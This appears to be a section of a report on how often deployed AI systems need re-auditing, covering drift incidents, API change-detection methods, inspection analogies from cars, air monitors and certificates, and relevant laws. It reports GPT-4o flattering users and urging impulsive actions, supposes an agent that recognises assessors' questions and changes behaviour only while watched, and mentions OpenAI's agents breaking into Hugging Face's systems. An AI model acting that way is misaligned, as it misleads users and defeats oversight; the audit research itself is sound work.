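On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and went ahead. Two days after the rollout finished, early usage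 and user feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, each with new training. A yearly audit would have missed most of those versions.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in Anthropic's serving systems that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates the program for Anthropic's chips, and sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault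 until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that affected Claude Code in spring 2026: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers.

| Change | Time until the developer reversed or fixed it |
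|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude: misrouted requests, from 5 August 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude: stray characters, from 25 August 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude: compiler fault, from late August 2025 | about 10 days for one model, 18 for another |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default, from 4 March 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning, from 26 March 2026 | 15 days |
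| Claude Code: shorter answers, from 16 April 2026 | 4 days |

The misrouting fix did not reach every platform until 18 September 2025. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, reported on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, that the company had identified the root causes.

A scheduled re-audit would probably have missed all of these changes. An assessor who visits every three months, on dates unrelated to the faults, has a 37% chance of visiting during the longest fault and a 4% chance of visiting during the shortest. In the inspection model, a lapse lasts until an audit finds it. Here, as far as the deployer could tell, the lapse ended by itself, and audits before and after it would both have passed. Even an audit during a fault might have missed it, because the developers' own evaluations missed most of these faults at first. Anthropic explains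 that its tests were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The misrouting also shows how a drift monitor can miss a fault. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. If 2% of a deployer's requests normally fail and 20% of misrouted ones do, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate only to 2.14%. A CUSUM designed for that rise would need about 220,000 labelled interactions to detect it, by the cautious formula. Misrouting 16% raises the rate to 4.9%, and the monitor would need about 760.

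Averages also don't show who is affected. A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so a few users had consistently poor results while most noticed nothing. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted. The calculation behind the 299 conversations requires independent trials, and repeated requests within a conversation are not independent because they tend to go to the same server.

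Checking each interaction works for some faults. A few lines of code can detect Thai characters in an English reply, and Anthropic has since added such a test before each release. No comparable rule would detect an answer that is slightly less well reasoned.

Users were the first to report most of these problems. Such reports can reveal drift, but they have no fixed threshold for raising an alarm, and in both 2025 and 2026 Anthropic could not at first tell them from the usual complaints. The company's relationship with its users can also suffer. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code customers had cancelled their subscriptions, that an AMD executive called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that users felt the company had dismissed their complaints. The users had no independent measurement to settle the dispute. Anthropic traced the last change when it ran a broader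 set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Users are also likely to report only the faults that bother them. The GPT-4o update had passed its trial because people liked it, and OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up ratings may have contributed to the flattery. Similarly, a customer who receives an undeserved €95 from the refund agent has no reason to complain. Published incidents are therefore weak evidence about lapses that please users or faults that nobody found. All these accounts come from the companies responsible, and outsiders can verify few of the details.

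### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

If the responses do not reliably identify the version, a deployer can try to recognise it by its behaviour. Unlike an audit, this test only has to show whether the identifier returns something different from before, so the questions need not concern refunds.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests because the requests share hardware with other traffic, so the method averages them over several replies from each date and measures how much the averages differ between two dates. It then shuffles the replies between the dates many times and counts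 how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

Hourly checks with the test would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. In trials on five small open-weight models, the test reliably detected when about one weight in 1,000 had been removed, whereas the better of the earlier methods needed one in 16 to be removed. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, all but one at six of the ten providers, where endpoints averaged a little over one suspected change a year.

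That happens to match the lapse rate assumed for the refund agent, but a detected change is not necessarily a lapse. New graphics processors or updated software can trigger the test, as a new model can, and the agent may still refuse improper refunds as before. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

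A later method works with the text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the likeliest reply. The trick depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. If only two tokens compete and the first leads by a margin *m* in the model's internal scores, its probability at temperature *T* is

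1/(1 + exp(−*m*/*T*))

When two tokens are perfectly tied, each appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update moves the first token ahead by a margin of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share rises to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, which a handful of requests would reveal. If the first token had already led by a margin of 1, it would appear practically every time at the low temperature both before and after the update, so the test would not detect the change.

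A tester can find border inputs without any knowledge of the model by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different replies. For most of the commercial endpoints tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text. The method requires control over the temperature, which some providers do not offer. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, did not accept a temperature setting in the venture audit. The tester may also have to find new border inputs after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint.

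These methods compare an endpoint with its own earlier behaviour, so a provider that has used a cheaper model from the start is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or mix that model's responses with those of a substitute. A fixed prompt such as the letter "x", sent every hour, would be easy to recognise.

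*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that substitute another model for only a fraction of requests. No single response reveals this, and honest providers also differ in settings such as temperature and default instructions, which affect how likely the text is under the advertised model. These settings shift all the responses together, whereas partial substitution affects only some. One audit uses 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in provider charges, and takes a few minutes of computing to score. The evaluation used two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Scoring requires the advertised model, so an outsider could not use the method on a model whose weights are secret.

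A fingerprint test of this kind would partly make up for the version record the retailer lacks. If someone had run one on GPT-4.1 from September 2025 onward, it might have shown when the model's behaviour changed, but not whether OpenAI had altered the weights or the servers. It would not have detected the three Claude Code changes, which Anthropic made in the product, not in the model's API. A test of the bare model would also miss the retailer's own edits to the refund agent's instructions. After an alarm, the assessor would have to rerun the refund conversations to find out whether the agent still pays fewer than 1 in 100 improper requests.

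## Records from other fields: vehicles, air pollution and web certificates

Repeated audits have shown that language models change after deployment, but they have not shown whether scheduled audits prevent harm. Governments have inspected cars and measured air pollution long enough to provide some evidence on this question. Web certificates are a closer technical parallel. Browsers tried to check them at every connection, but this worked badly, so the industry moved towards certificates that expire sooner.

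### Cars inspected every year, once or never

From 1986 to 1990, Norway ran a randomised trial of periodic car inspection. Stein Fosser of the country's Institute of Transport Economics assigned about 204,000 cars to three groups. Inspectors examined about 46,000 cars every year for three years, another 46,000 once, and the remaining 112,000 not at all. Insurance companies supplied the accident records. *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries* (Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues, 2021), a review of studies of individual vehicles or drivers, reports that crash rates did not differ significantly between the three groups. The review found no other experiment.

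Berger's *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*, a French review of the research, reports that the trial could detect differences of more than 3%. Whether that is sensitive enough depends on the share of crashes caused by vehicle defects, which estimates for developed countries put at 3% to 19%. If the true share were 19% and annual inspection prevented half of those crashes, the total would fall by 9.5%, which Fosser's trial would have detected. If the share were 3%, even perfect inspection would have had a barely detectable effect. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't exclude a small one.

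Norwegian inspectors also stopped vehicles at random by the roadside, so some cars in the third group were checked too. Berger reports 285,000 roadside checks in 1989, compared with 150,000 periodic inspections. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues say that roadside checks reached up to 20% of vehicles a year. At that rate, almost half of the "uninspected" cars would have had at least one roadside check within three years. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding scheduled inspections to random ones, which may be much smaller than the effect of scheduled inspections alone. It also covered only cars about 7 to 11 years old, and some owners missed their inspections.

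Inspection did improve the technical condition of the cars. A later Norwegian study of 253,098 cars, published by Christensen and Elvik in 2007, also found that inspections greatly reduced defects. Cars with defects had slightly more accidents, so accidents should have fallen. Instead, the crash rate was 2.6% higher after one inspection, which could be chance, and 8.4% higher after two, which was statistically significant. Christensen and Elvik suggested that drivers may take more risks once they believe their car is safe. Alternatively, owners who neglect their brakes may also drive carelessly, in which case new brakes would not remove the main cause of their accidents. The study had no data on the drivers to test either explanation.

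Danish researchers Olesen, Øhlenschlæger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the safety benefit of a car inspection fades before the next one. In *Effekten af periodisk syn på ulykkesrisikoen*, they matched each of 72,089 cars involved in crashes with five random cars of the same age, weight and make. If the benefit fades, the crashed cars should on average have gone longer since their last inspection. The researchers found no such pattern overall. Crash risk was 3% higher three to six months after an inspection than just after it, but this result was only marginally significant. They concluded that the evidence did not justify inspecting cars more often than the current schedule of every two years from a car's fourth year. Danish owners of cars and vans already pay about €85 million a year for these inspections, or €67 per inspection.

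All the cars in the Danish study had been inspected as required, so the study can't show what would happen if Denmark abolished inspections. A benefit that lasted the full two years would produce the same result as no benefit. Registration numbers were missing for about a third of the vehicles in crashes, which may have hidden part of an effect.

Other studies are more favourable to inspection, but all of them are observational. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues summarise three:

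| Place | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Inspected and uninspected cars | 9.1% fewer crashes among inspected cars |
| New Zealand | Inspections every six months and every year | 8% fewer crashes with six-monthly inspections |
| Auckland | Drivers in hospital after a crash and other drivers | Odds of such a crash 2.7 times as high without a valid certificate |

In Alabama, inspection was voluntary, so careful owners may have been more likely to choose it. The Auckland figure is too large to reflect defects alone if defects cause at most a fifth of crashes. The New Zealand result is more plausible, but the cars inspected every six months were also older, and the researchers could only adjust for this statistically.

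White (1986), in *Does periodic vehicle inspection prevent accidents*, found that accidents were least likely immediately after an inspection and became more likely with time. The estimate implies that a car's crash rate rises by 2.8% a week, doubling in about 25 weeks. Brakes and tyres do not usually wear that fast, so something else probably changed too, such as how much people drove. CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* covers all 50 states over 44 years and associates active inspection programmes with lower death rates, but CITA's members are vehicle inspection organisations with an interest in the result. Another comparison of American states, cited by Olesen and colleagues, found no effect on fatal crashes.

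Inspections may do more good when they concentrate on vehicles or firms that are likely to have problems. *The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits* (Moses and Savage, 1992) found that many parts of the federal audits of American haulage companies had no connection with a firm's safety record, yet firms that had failed one audit appeared to become substantially safer after another. Some of that improvement could be chance, since firms picked for a bad result tend to do better the next time. Elvik (2022) found that more technical inspections of heavy vehicles in Norway were associated with fewer accidents. NewsInEnglish.no reported that Norwegian transport researchers had proposed inspecting only cars more than 12 years old. The Danish study gives that proposal little support, because it found no special effect for cars aged ten years or more.

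The car studies suggest that scheduled inspections can improve what the inspector measures without much reducing the harm people care about. An audit of the refund agent could have the same weakness. If most of the retailer's losses come from the voucher tool, a perfect score in the 299 refund conversations will hardly reduce them. To know whether its audits work, a retailer should therefore count undeserved payments as well as failed tests.

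The null result on vehicle inspections is weak evidence against re-auditing AI systems. Worn brakes cause a crash only in certain traffic, and the driver can compensate by braking earlier. A lapsed refund agent pays the undeserved claim directly, with no one in between to compensate for the fault. Cars also wear out separately and slowly, whereas a provider can replace the model behind thousands of agents overnight. The average benefit of inspecting many slightly worn cars is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of finding one such replacement early.

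### Air monitors with a published schedule

A car owner who repairs the brakes before an inspection has done what the inspector wanted, but someone responsible for air pollution can prepare by reducing it only on the day it is measured.

The US Clean Air Act limits the concentration of small particles in outdoor air. Measuring these particles usually involves collecting filters and analysing them in a laboratory, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows many sites to measure on only one day in six. It publishes the dates a year in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the air on measured and unmeasured days. The ground monitors were off on unmeasured days, so he used a NASA satellite that passes overhead at about 10:30 every morning and estimates the particles in the air from their effect on sunlight.

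Around 1,193 sites in 563 counties, the satellite recorded 1.6% more particle pollution on unmeasured days than on measured days between 2001 and 2013. That is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar on the five unmeasured days in each six-day cycle and lower only on the measured day. Few other explanations fit this pattern, because neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle.

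Zou tested the explanation in places where nobody had a reason to time their emissions. Sites that measured every day showed no difference between the days of the six-day cycle. When 490 of the one-in-six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, although the EPA kept publishing the calendar. There was also no gap around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit for outdoor air. Knowing the date made a difference only where a bad reading could have consequences. A county that exceeds the limit for particles faces stricter rules for its factories and can eventually lose federal money for roads.

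The gap was largest when those consequences were most likely. If the previous month's average for fine particles had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, pollution was over 7% higher on unmeasured days. There was no gap when recent pollution had been well below the limit. Suppose a county's usual level is 16 micrograms and its ground readings drop by the same proportion on measured days. The monitor would record just under 15, so the county would appear to meet the limit despite exceeding it.

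People could have produced this gap by moving emissions from measured days to unmeasured ones, or by briefly reducing them on measured days. The closed sites suggest a brief reduction, because after a site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have taken measurements and changed little on the others. The unmeasured days therefore show roughly normal pollution levels, and the official readings were too low.

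Zou thinks local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. Factories rarely have the previous month's readings and would find it hard to act together, while local agencies forecast air quality every day. The agencies also issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. These warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a measured day, which accounts for roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings. The evidence is indirect because the satellite detected cleaner air, but Zou did not observe anyone deciding to reduce pollution because of the monitor.

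Measuring every day costs about twice as much as measuring one day in six. The EPA's 1993 figures are about $41,000 and $21,000 a year per site. Even measuring one day in three seems to help. At those sites the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou did find a response at the ones far from any daily monitor.

Zou's study shows that window dressing, which the theory of inspection predicts, occurs in practice even when it requires many people to cooperate. It could be more severe with AI, because a retailer can restore strict instructions to its refund agent with one edit and undo the edit after the assessor leaves, whereas a city can't easily clean its air for a day. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which Zou mentions, needed no human effort on the day of the test because the cars' software recognised test conditions and reduced emissions. A provider or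 an agent that can recognise an assessor's questions could similarly change its behaviour only while it is being assessed.

Someone with independent data could look for window dressing as Zou did. The retailer's bank, for example, could compare the share of damage claims approved in audit weeks and in other weeks. If the agent normally approves 60% of claims but only 50% during audits, the bank needs fewer than 400 claims from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 60% to 59% would take about 38,000 from each. The retailer could prevent this comparison from working by giving the assessor a separate copy of the agent, which is a reason to test the copy that customers use.

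The study doesn't cover lapses that the provider causes. The provider doesn't know when the retailer's assessor will visit, so it has no reason to time its updates around the visit. Daily audits of the refund agent might also cost more than daily air measurements. Software can repeat the 299 conversations at little cost, but someone must first establish the right answers for any new conversations, which could reveal faults that the old ones miss.

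### When the operator controls the monitor

A daily monitor covers every day only if it stays on. In the United States, local governments often operate the monitors used to determine whether they have met federal air pollution limits. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for monitors that stopped when the air was bad. They used days when a local government had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecast, because it expected a high reading on those days.

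Mu and colleagues began with an air pollution monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, whose operator was suspected of deliberately switching it off during a large traffic jam in 2013. It recorded 33% less often on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. With so many monitors, some would look suspicious by chance, so they used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. Their results can show that the missing readings are consistent with deliberate shutdowns, but they can't establish why a particular monitor stopped.

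Missing records can also make a drift monitor understate an AI system's error rate. Suppose the refund agent decides 2% of requests wrongly on nine days out of ten and 10% on the remaining day, when many unusual claims arrive. Its true average is 2.8%. If the log loses a third of the decisions made on bad days, the monitor reports 2.55%, and if it loses all of them, the monitor reports 2%. This can happen without the retailer intending it, because logging software may fail under the same heavy load that causes the errors. A simple safeguard is to raise an alarm when records are missing and to compare the number of logged decisions with the number of payments.

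Hiring an outside firm to run a monitor may not make the monitoring independent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 study of pollution control in China, examines firms that operate air monitors in cities and also win other contracts from the same cities. The firms did not choose cities with particular economic or environmental characteristics, and none ran monitors in its home city, which makes it easier to separate the contracts' effect from other influences. Air pollution dropped clearly around the time a city signed such a contract with its monitoring firm. The reform increased these contracts in cities whose officials were still eligible for promotion, but not where the officials were 58 or older. Officials who could still be promoted may therefore have had a reason to stay on good terms with the firm.

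Such a firm is not fully independent, much like an outside auditor who hopes for the client's next contract. Continuous monitoring may even increase this risk, because it gives the firm and its client more opportunities to do business than a yearly visit does.

Anyone with a satellite can measure air pollution without the operator's permission, but outsiders need that permission to check most AI systems. The nearest equivalents for the refund agent are the payment log and the returned parcels. The bank has its own record of the payments, but only the retailer can open the parcels, so an outsider could find missing payments more easily than wrong decisions.

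### Web certificates: checking each connection or renewing often

When a browser opens a secure web page, the site presents a certificate. In it, an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name, or address. The site proves that it holds the matching private key, and the browser then encrypts the connection. To obtain a certificate, the owner must show control of the domain, typically by placing a code from the authority on the site or in the domain's public records. Software can complete the whole procedure in seconds.

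A web certificate can lapse before its expiry date. A thief who copies the private key can impersonate the site, and a former owner may still hold a valid certificate after selling the domain. The issuing authority can *revoke* the certificate, or declare it invalid early, but this protects a visitor only if the browser receives notice of the revocation.

For years, many browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to try to check at each new connection whether a site's certificate had been revoked. The browser sent the certificate's serial number to the certificate authority's server and received a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This checked only the certificate's status, not what the site did with its visitors' data.

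Browser makers had to decide what to do when an OCSP request got no reply. The authority's server might be down, or a hotel's wireless network might block everything until the guest logged in. If a browser refused such connections, a fault at one authority would cut off every site that used it. Browsers therefore usually let the connection go ahead, an approach called soft failure. But a thief who wants to use a stolen key normally has to intercept the victim's connection, and can then block the OCSP request as well. The check would get no answer during the attack it was meant to stop, and the browser would connect anyway.

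Adam Langley, a Google engineer, made this argument in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), where he announced that Chrome would stop making these checks by default. He put the median delay for a successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the average at nearly a second. The checks also let the authority see which sites were being opened from a visitor's internet address. A site can avoid both problems by stapling, which means fetching the signed reply itself and attaching it to the certificate. Stapling doesn't stop a thief unless the browser requires the reply, because the thief can leave it out.

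Browsers increasingly download information about revoked certificates in advance instead. Chrome uses a selected list, and Firefox uses a compressed one that covers far more certificates. The browser can then look up a certificate on the user's computer without delay and without revealing the lookup to anyone. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists.

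The industry has also shortened the maximum lifetime of certificates, so that less depends on revocation. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted the following limits in April 2025 in ballot SC-081v3.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of reused proof of domain control |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
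| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The current maximum is therefore 200 days. The last column matters because an authority may issue a new certificate using an earlier proof. Under the current rules, that proof can be 200 days old when the certificate begins and 400 days old when it expires. From March 2029, the maximum age at expiry will be 57 days. An AI certification could also rest on older evidence than its date suggests if an assessor renewed it every quarter from test results collected the year before.

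Shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long a stolen key can be used, even if the revocation never reaches the browser. The key stays usable for half the certificate's lifetime on average, just as a lapse between two audits goes undetected for half the interval on average. That is 100 days for a 200-day certificate and about three days for the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt also issues. The Forum's rules no longer require revocation information for certificates that last seven days or less, because a revocation would hardly take effect before the certificate expired.

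Such short lifetimes are practical only with automatic renewal. A site with 47-day certificates needs about eight a year, and one with six-day certificates needs more than 60. Renewal does not limit the damage from a stolen private key if the site keeps using that key. The site sends its new certificate to every visitor, so the thief can use it too, and the lapse continues under a certificate with a recent date.

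A browser needs only a clock to see that a certificate has expired, so an attacker can't make the certificate look valid by blocking a message, as they can with an OCSP check. The browser then warns the visitor or blocks the page. If renewal fails, the site loses visitors, so its owner has a strong reason to fix the problem.

This part of the design could carry over to AI systems. The retailer's payment system could accept refunds from the agent only while the agent's authorisation is current, and send claims to employees once it expires. If the system instead asked an outside checker about every refund, the retailer would have to decide what happens when the checker doesn't answer. Paying anyway would give fraudsters a reason to overload the checker, while refusing would stop genuine refunds during every outage. An outside checker would also receive customers' messages and order details,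 which reveal more than the name of a website.

The short intervals are harder to apply to AI systems. A renewed web certificate confirms only that someone controls a domain name, which software can verify almost for free, so a fraudulent shop can obtain a valid certificate for its own domain. The refund agent's certification covers how the agent behaves. At $50,000 per audit, a 47-day schedule would cost the retailer about $487,000 a year in fees and harm under the earlier assumptions, compared with $384,000 for quarterly audits.

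Continuity is the part of the guarantee that most resembles control of a domain. A provider could confirm every few days, without running any conversations, that an identifier still refers to the same weights, filters and server settings. Each confirmation could take little work, because the provider's software already has to record which version it is running. However, an assessor without access to the provider's servers would have to rely on the provider's own report, whereas a certificate authority tests control of a domain itself.

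## What laws and standards require, and what assessors report

Most AI systems have no certificate because few laws require one, and those certificates that exist may run for several years. Since a system can stop meeting its certification requirements overnight, the important rules are those that set how often someone must re-examine it and what ends a certification early.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of products, such as lifts, that already need outside approval. The others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. A retailer's agent that refunds broken vases belongs to neither group, but a language model the retailer used to rank job applicants would be high-risk.

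The retailer could still assess the hiring system without an outside assessor. For hiring and most other purposes in Annex III, Article 43 requires internal control, in which the system's provider checks it against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, which here is the retailer, not the company that rents out the model. The Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, only for biometric systems whose provider has not fully applied the official standards, and for products whose own safety law requires one.

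Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to five years for products and four years for systems in Annex III, and each renewal requires a new assessment. If a system lapses once a year on average, like the refund agent, and nobody repairs it before the certificate runs out, a four-year certificate would be accurate for about 25% of its term, compared with 63% for a one-year certificate. That lapse rate is more realistic for a rented language model than for a lift. The notified body for a biometric system also audits the provider's quality management periodically and may retest the system during these audits, but the Act doesn't specify how often they must happen. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline.

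Article 43(4) requires a new assessment sooner if the system undergoes a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Applying this definition requires knowing about the change and measuring its effect. If the model's supplier updates its software and the hiring system starts to rank women lower, the retailer must get a new assessment, but it can find out that it needs one only through the kind of testing that the assessment would involve. A change in who applies for jobs does not count as a modification, because the system is the same.

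When a system learns in operation, changes that the provider described in its documentation before the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This lets the system adapt within limits that an assessor can examine in advance, but a provider that assesses itself both sets and examines those limits.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to judge whether it still complies. It does not specify a statistic, alarm threshold or frequency, so a provider could satisfy it with a drift monitor or with something much weaker. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system no longer conforms to correct, withdraw or disable it immediately. The Act requires deployers to keep the system's logs for only six months, so an assessor who comes once a year may find no records of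 a lapse that began ten months earlier.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. Most systems already in use by then will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so their owners have a reason not to make such changes.

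### New York City, Illinois and California

New York City's Local Law 144 has a fixed interval and, unlike the European rules, a record of enforcement. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

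impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. The employer only has to publish the figures and notify candidates. The yearly audit therefore provides a dated measurement but doesn't certify that the tool met a requirement. The law also doesn't require an earlier audit when the tool changes, so an employer could replace the model in February and rely on January's figures until the next January.

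An annual audit can't shorten the exposure window if employers skip it and nobody notices, and few employers appear to publish audit results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or has no such tool. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's review of 32 companies had found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

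In Illinois, SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028, so there is no record of compliance yet.

California requires both scheduled reviews and updates after a change. Under privacy regulations in force since January 2026, a business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. It must review this assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The business does the assessment itself. The same regulations phase in yearly cybersecurity audits, with the first reports from the largest businesses due in April 2028, but the auditor may be an employee. The state's SB 53, a law for developers of the most capable models, also took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to review their published safety framework every year and to publish a report whenever they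 deploy a new or substantially modified model. SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

### A three-year certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how the organisation assesses their risks. Certification is voluntary and follows the general rules for management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certificate lasts three years. The certification body visits at least once a year for a surveillance audit and carries out a full recertification audit before renewing the certificate. It can also visit at short notice after a complaint or an important change. It suspends the certificate if the organisation refuses the visits or persistently fails to meet the standard.

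The certificate describes the organisation's procedures, not the behaviour of any particular system, so the retailer could hold one while its refund agent pays €900 to a fraudster. The standard does require a new risk assessment when a significant change is planned or occurs, so someone at a certified retailer should at least ask how a new voucher tool affects the refund limit. Brecker and colleagues describe a similar cycle for certificates under the EU's data protection regulation, which last three years with yearly surveillance, provided the system does not change substantially.

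### ETSI's specification for continuous auditing

On 27 January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI published TS 104 008, a specification for assessing AI systems continuously through a method called continuous auditing based conformity assessment (CABCA). ETSI (2026) presents it as a response to the limits of audits that describe a single point in time, and as a way to meet the AI Act's monitoring duty. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the procedure, which the refund agent can illustrate.

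The retailer first gathers every requirement that applies to the agent, whether from laws, standards, customers or its own policies, into a single specification. It then translates each requirement into something software can measure. For example, "Refund only damaged goods" belongs to the quality dimension of accuracy. The risk is that the agent believes a false claim, the metric is the share of improper requests it pays, and the threshold is 1%. The retailer writes the metric and threshold in machine-readable form.

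A scheduled date can then trigger an assessment cycle, as can an event such as a model update, a shift in the data or an unusual drop in performance. The steps are the same in either case. Software collects evidence from logs, test results, model parameters and data samples. An assessment engine compares the results with the thresholds, links each finding to the relevant requirement and updates the agent's conformity status. Reports stay on file, so an assessor can trace how the status has changed. If the retailer corrects a fault, the next cycle measures whether the correction worked.

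CABCA combines scheduled re-audits, change-triggered re-audits and drift monitors in one procedure. It reports on payments without blocking them, so it isn't a per-interaction check. Its event triggers miss changes that the model's supplier doesn't announce, unless something like an hourly fingerprint test detects them.

Automation speeds up the calculation more than the collection of evidence. Suppose employees check 20 of the agent's decisions a day and one request in ten is improper. They find two improper requests a day, so they need about 150 days to collect 299, the number used for the original certification. Software could update the agent's conformity status every hour, but showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence would still require five months of evidence. ETSI expects its framework to detect violations in real time. That is realistic for a payment above €100, which appears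 in the log at once, but not for a refund on undamaged goods. ETSI's announcement includes no measurements of detection delay.

The specification allows two ways of judging the results. In a self-assessment, the AI system's provider reviews them and records the status. In a third-party assessment, an outside auditor gets access to the reports and evidence through a secure interface. Either can support certification. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a description of the method by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, adds that the reports go to an authority that decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate. The institute puts the usual interval between traditional audits at six to twelve months, so prompt revocation could considerably shorten the time a system stays certified after it stops meeting the requirements.

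Even on the third-party route, the organisation under audit sets the scope, chooses the metrics, runs the infrastructure and carries out the cycles. If the retailer leaves the voucher tool out of the scope, the outside auditor will keep receiving accurate figures about refunds but none about vouchers. To judge independently, the auditor must therefore examine the list of metrics as well as the results. The specification does require the provider to name a person responsible for each risk, so the auditor at least knows whom to ask.

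Following the specification is voluntary and creates no legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Article 40 reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards, and the specification is not one.

### The White House accord

The largest American developers have also made commitments, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent board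 committee receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

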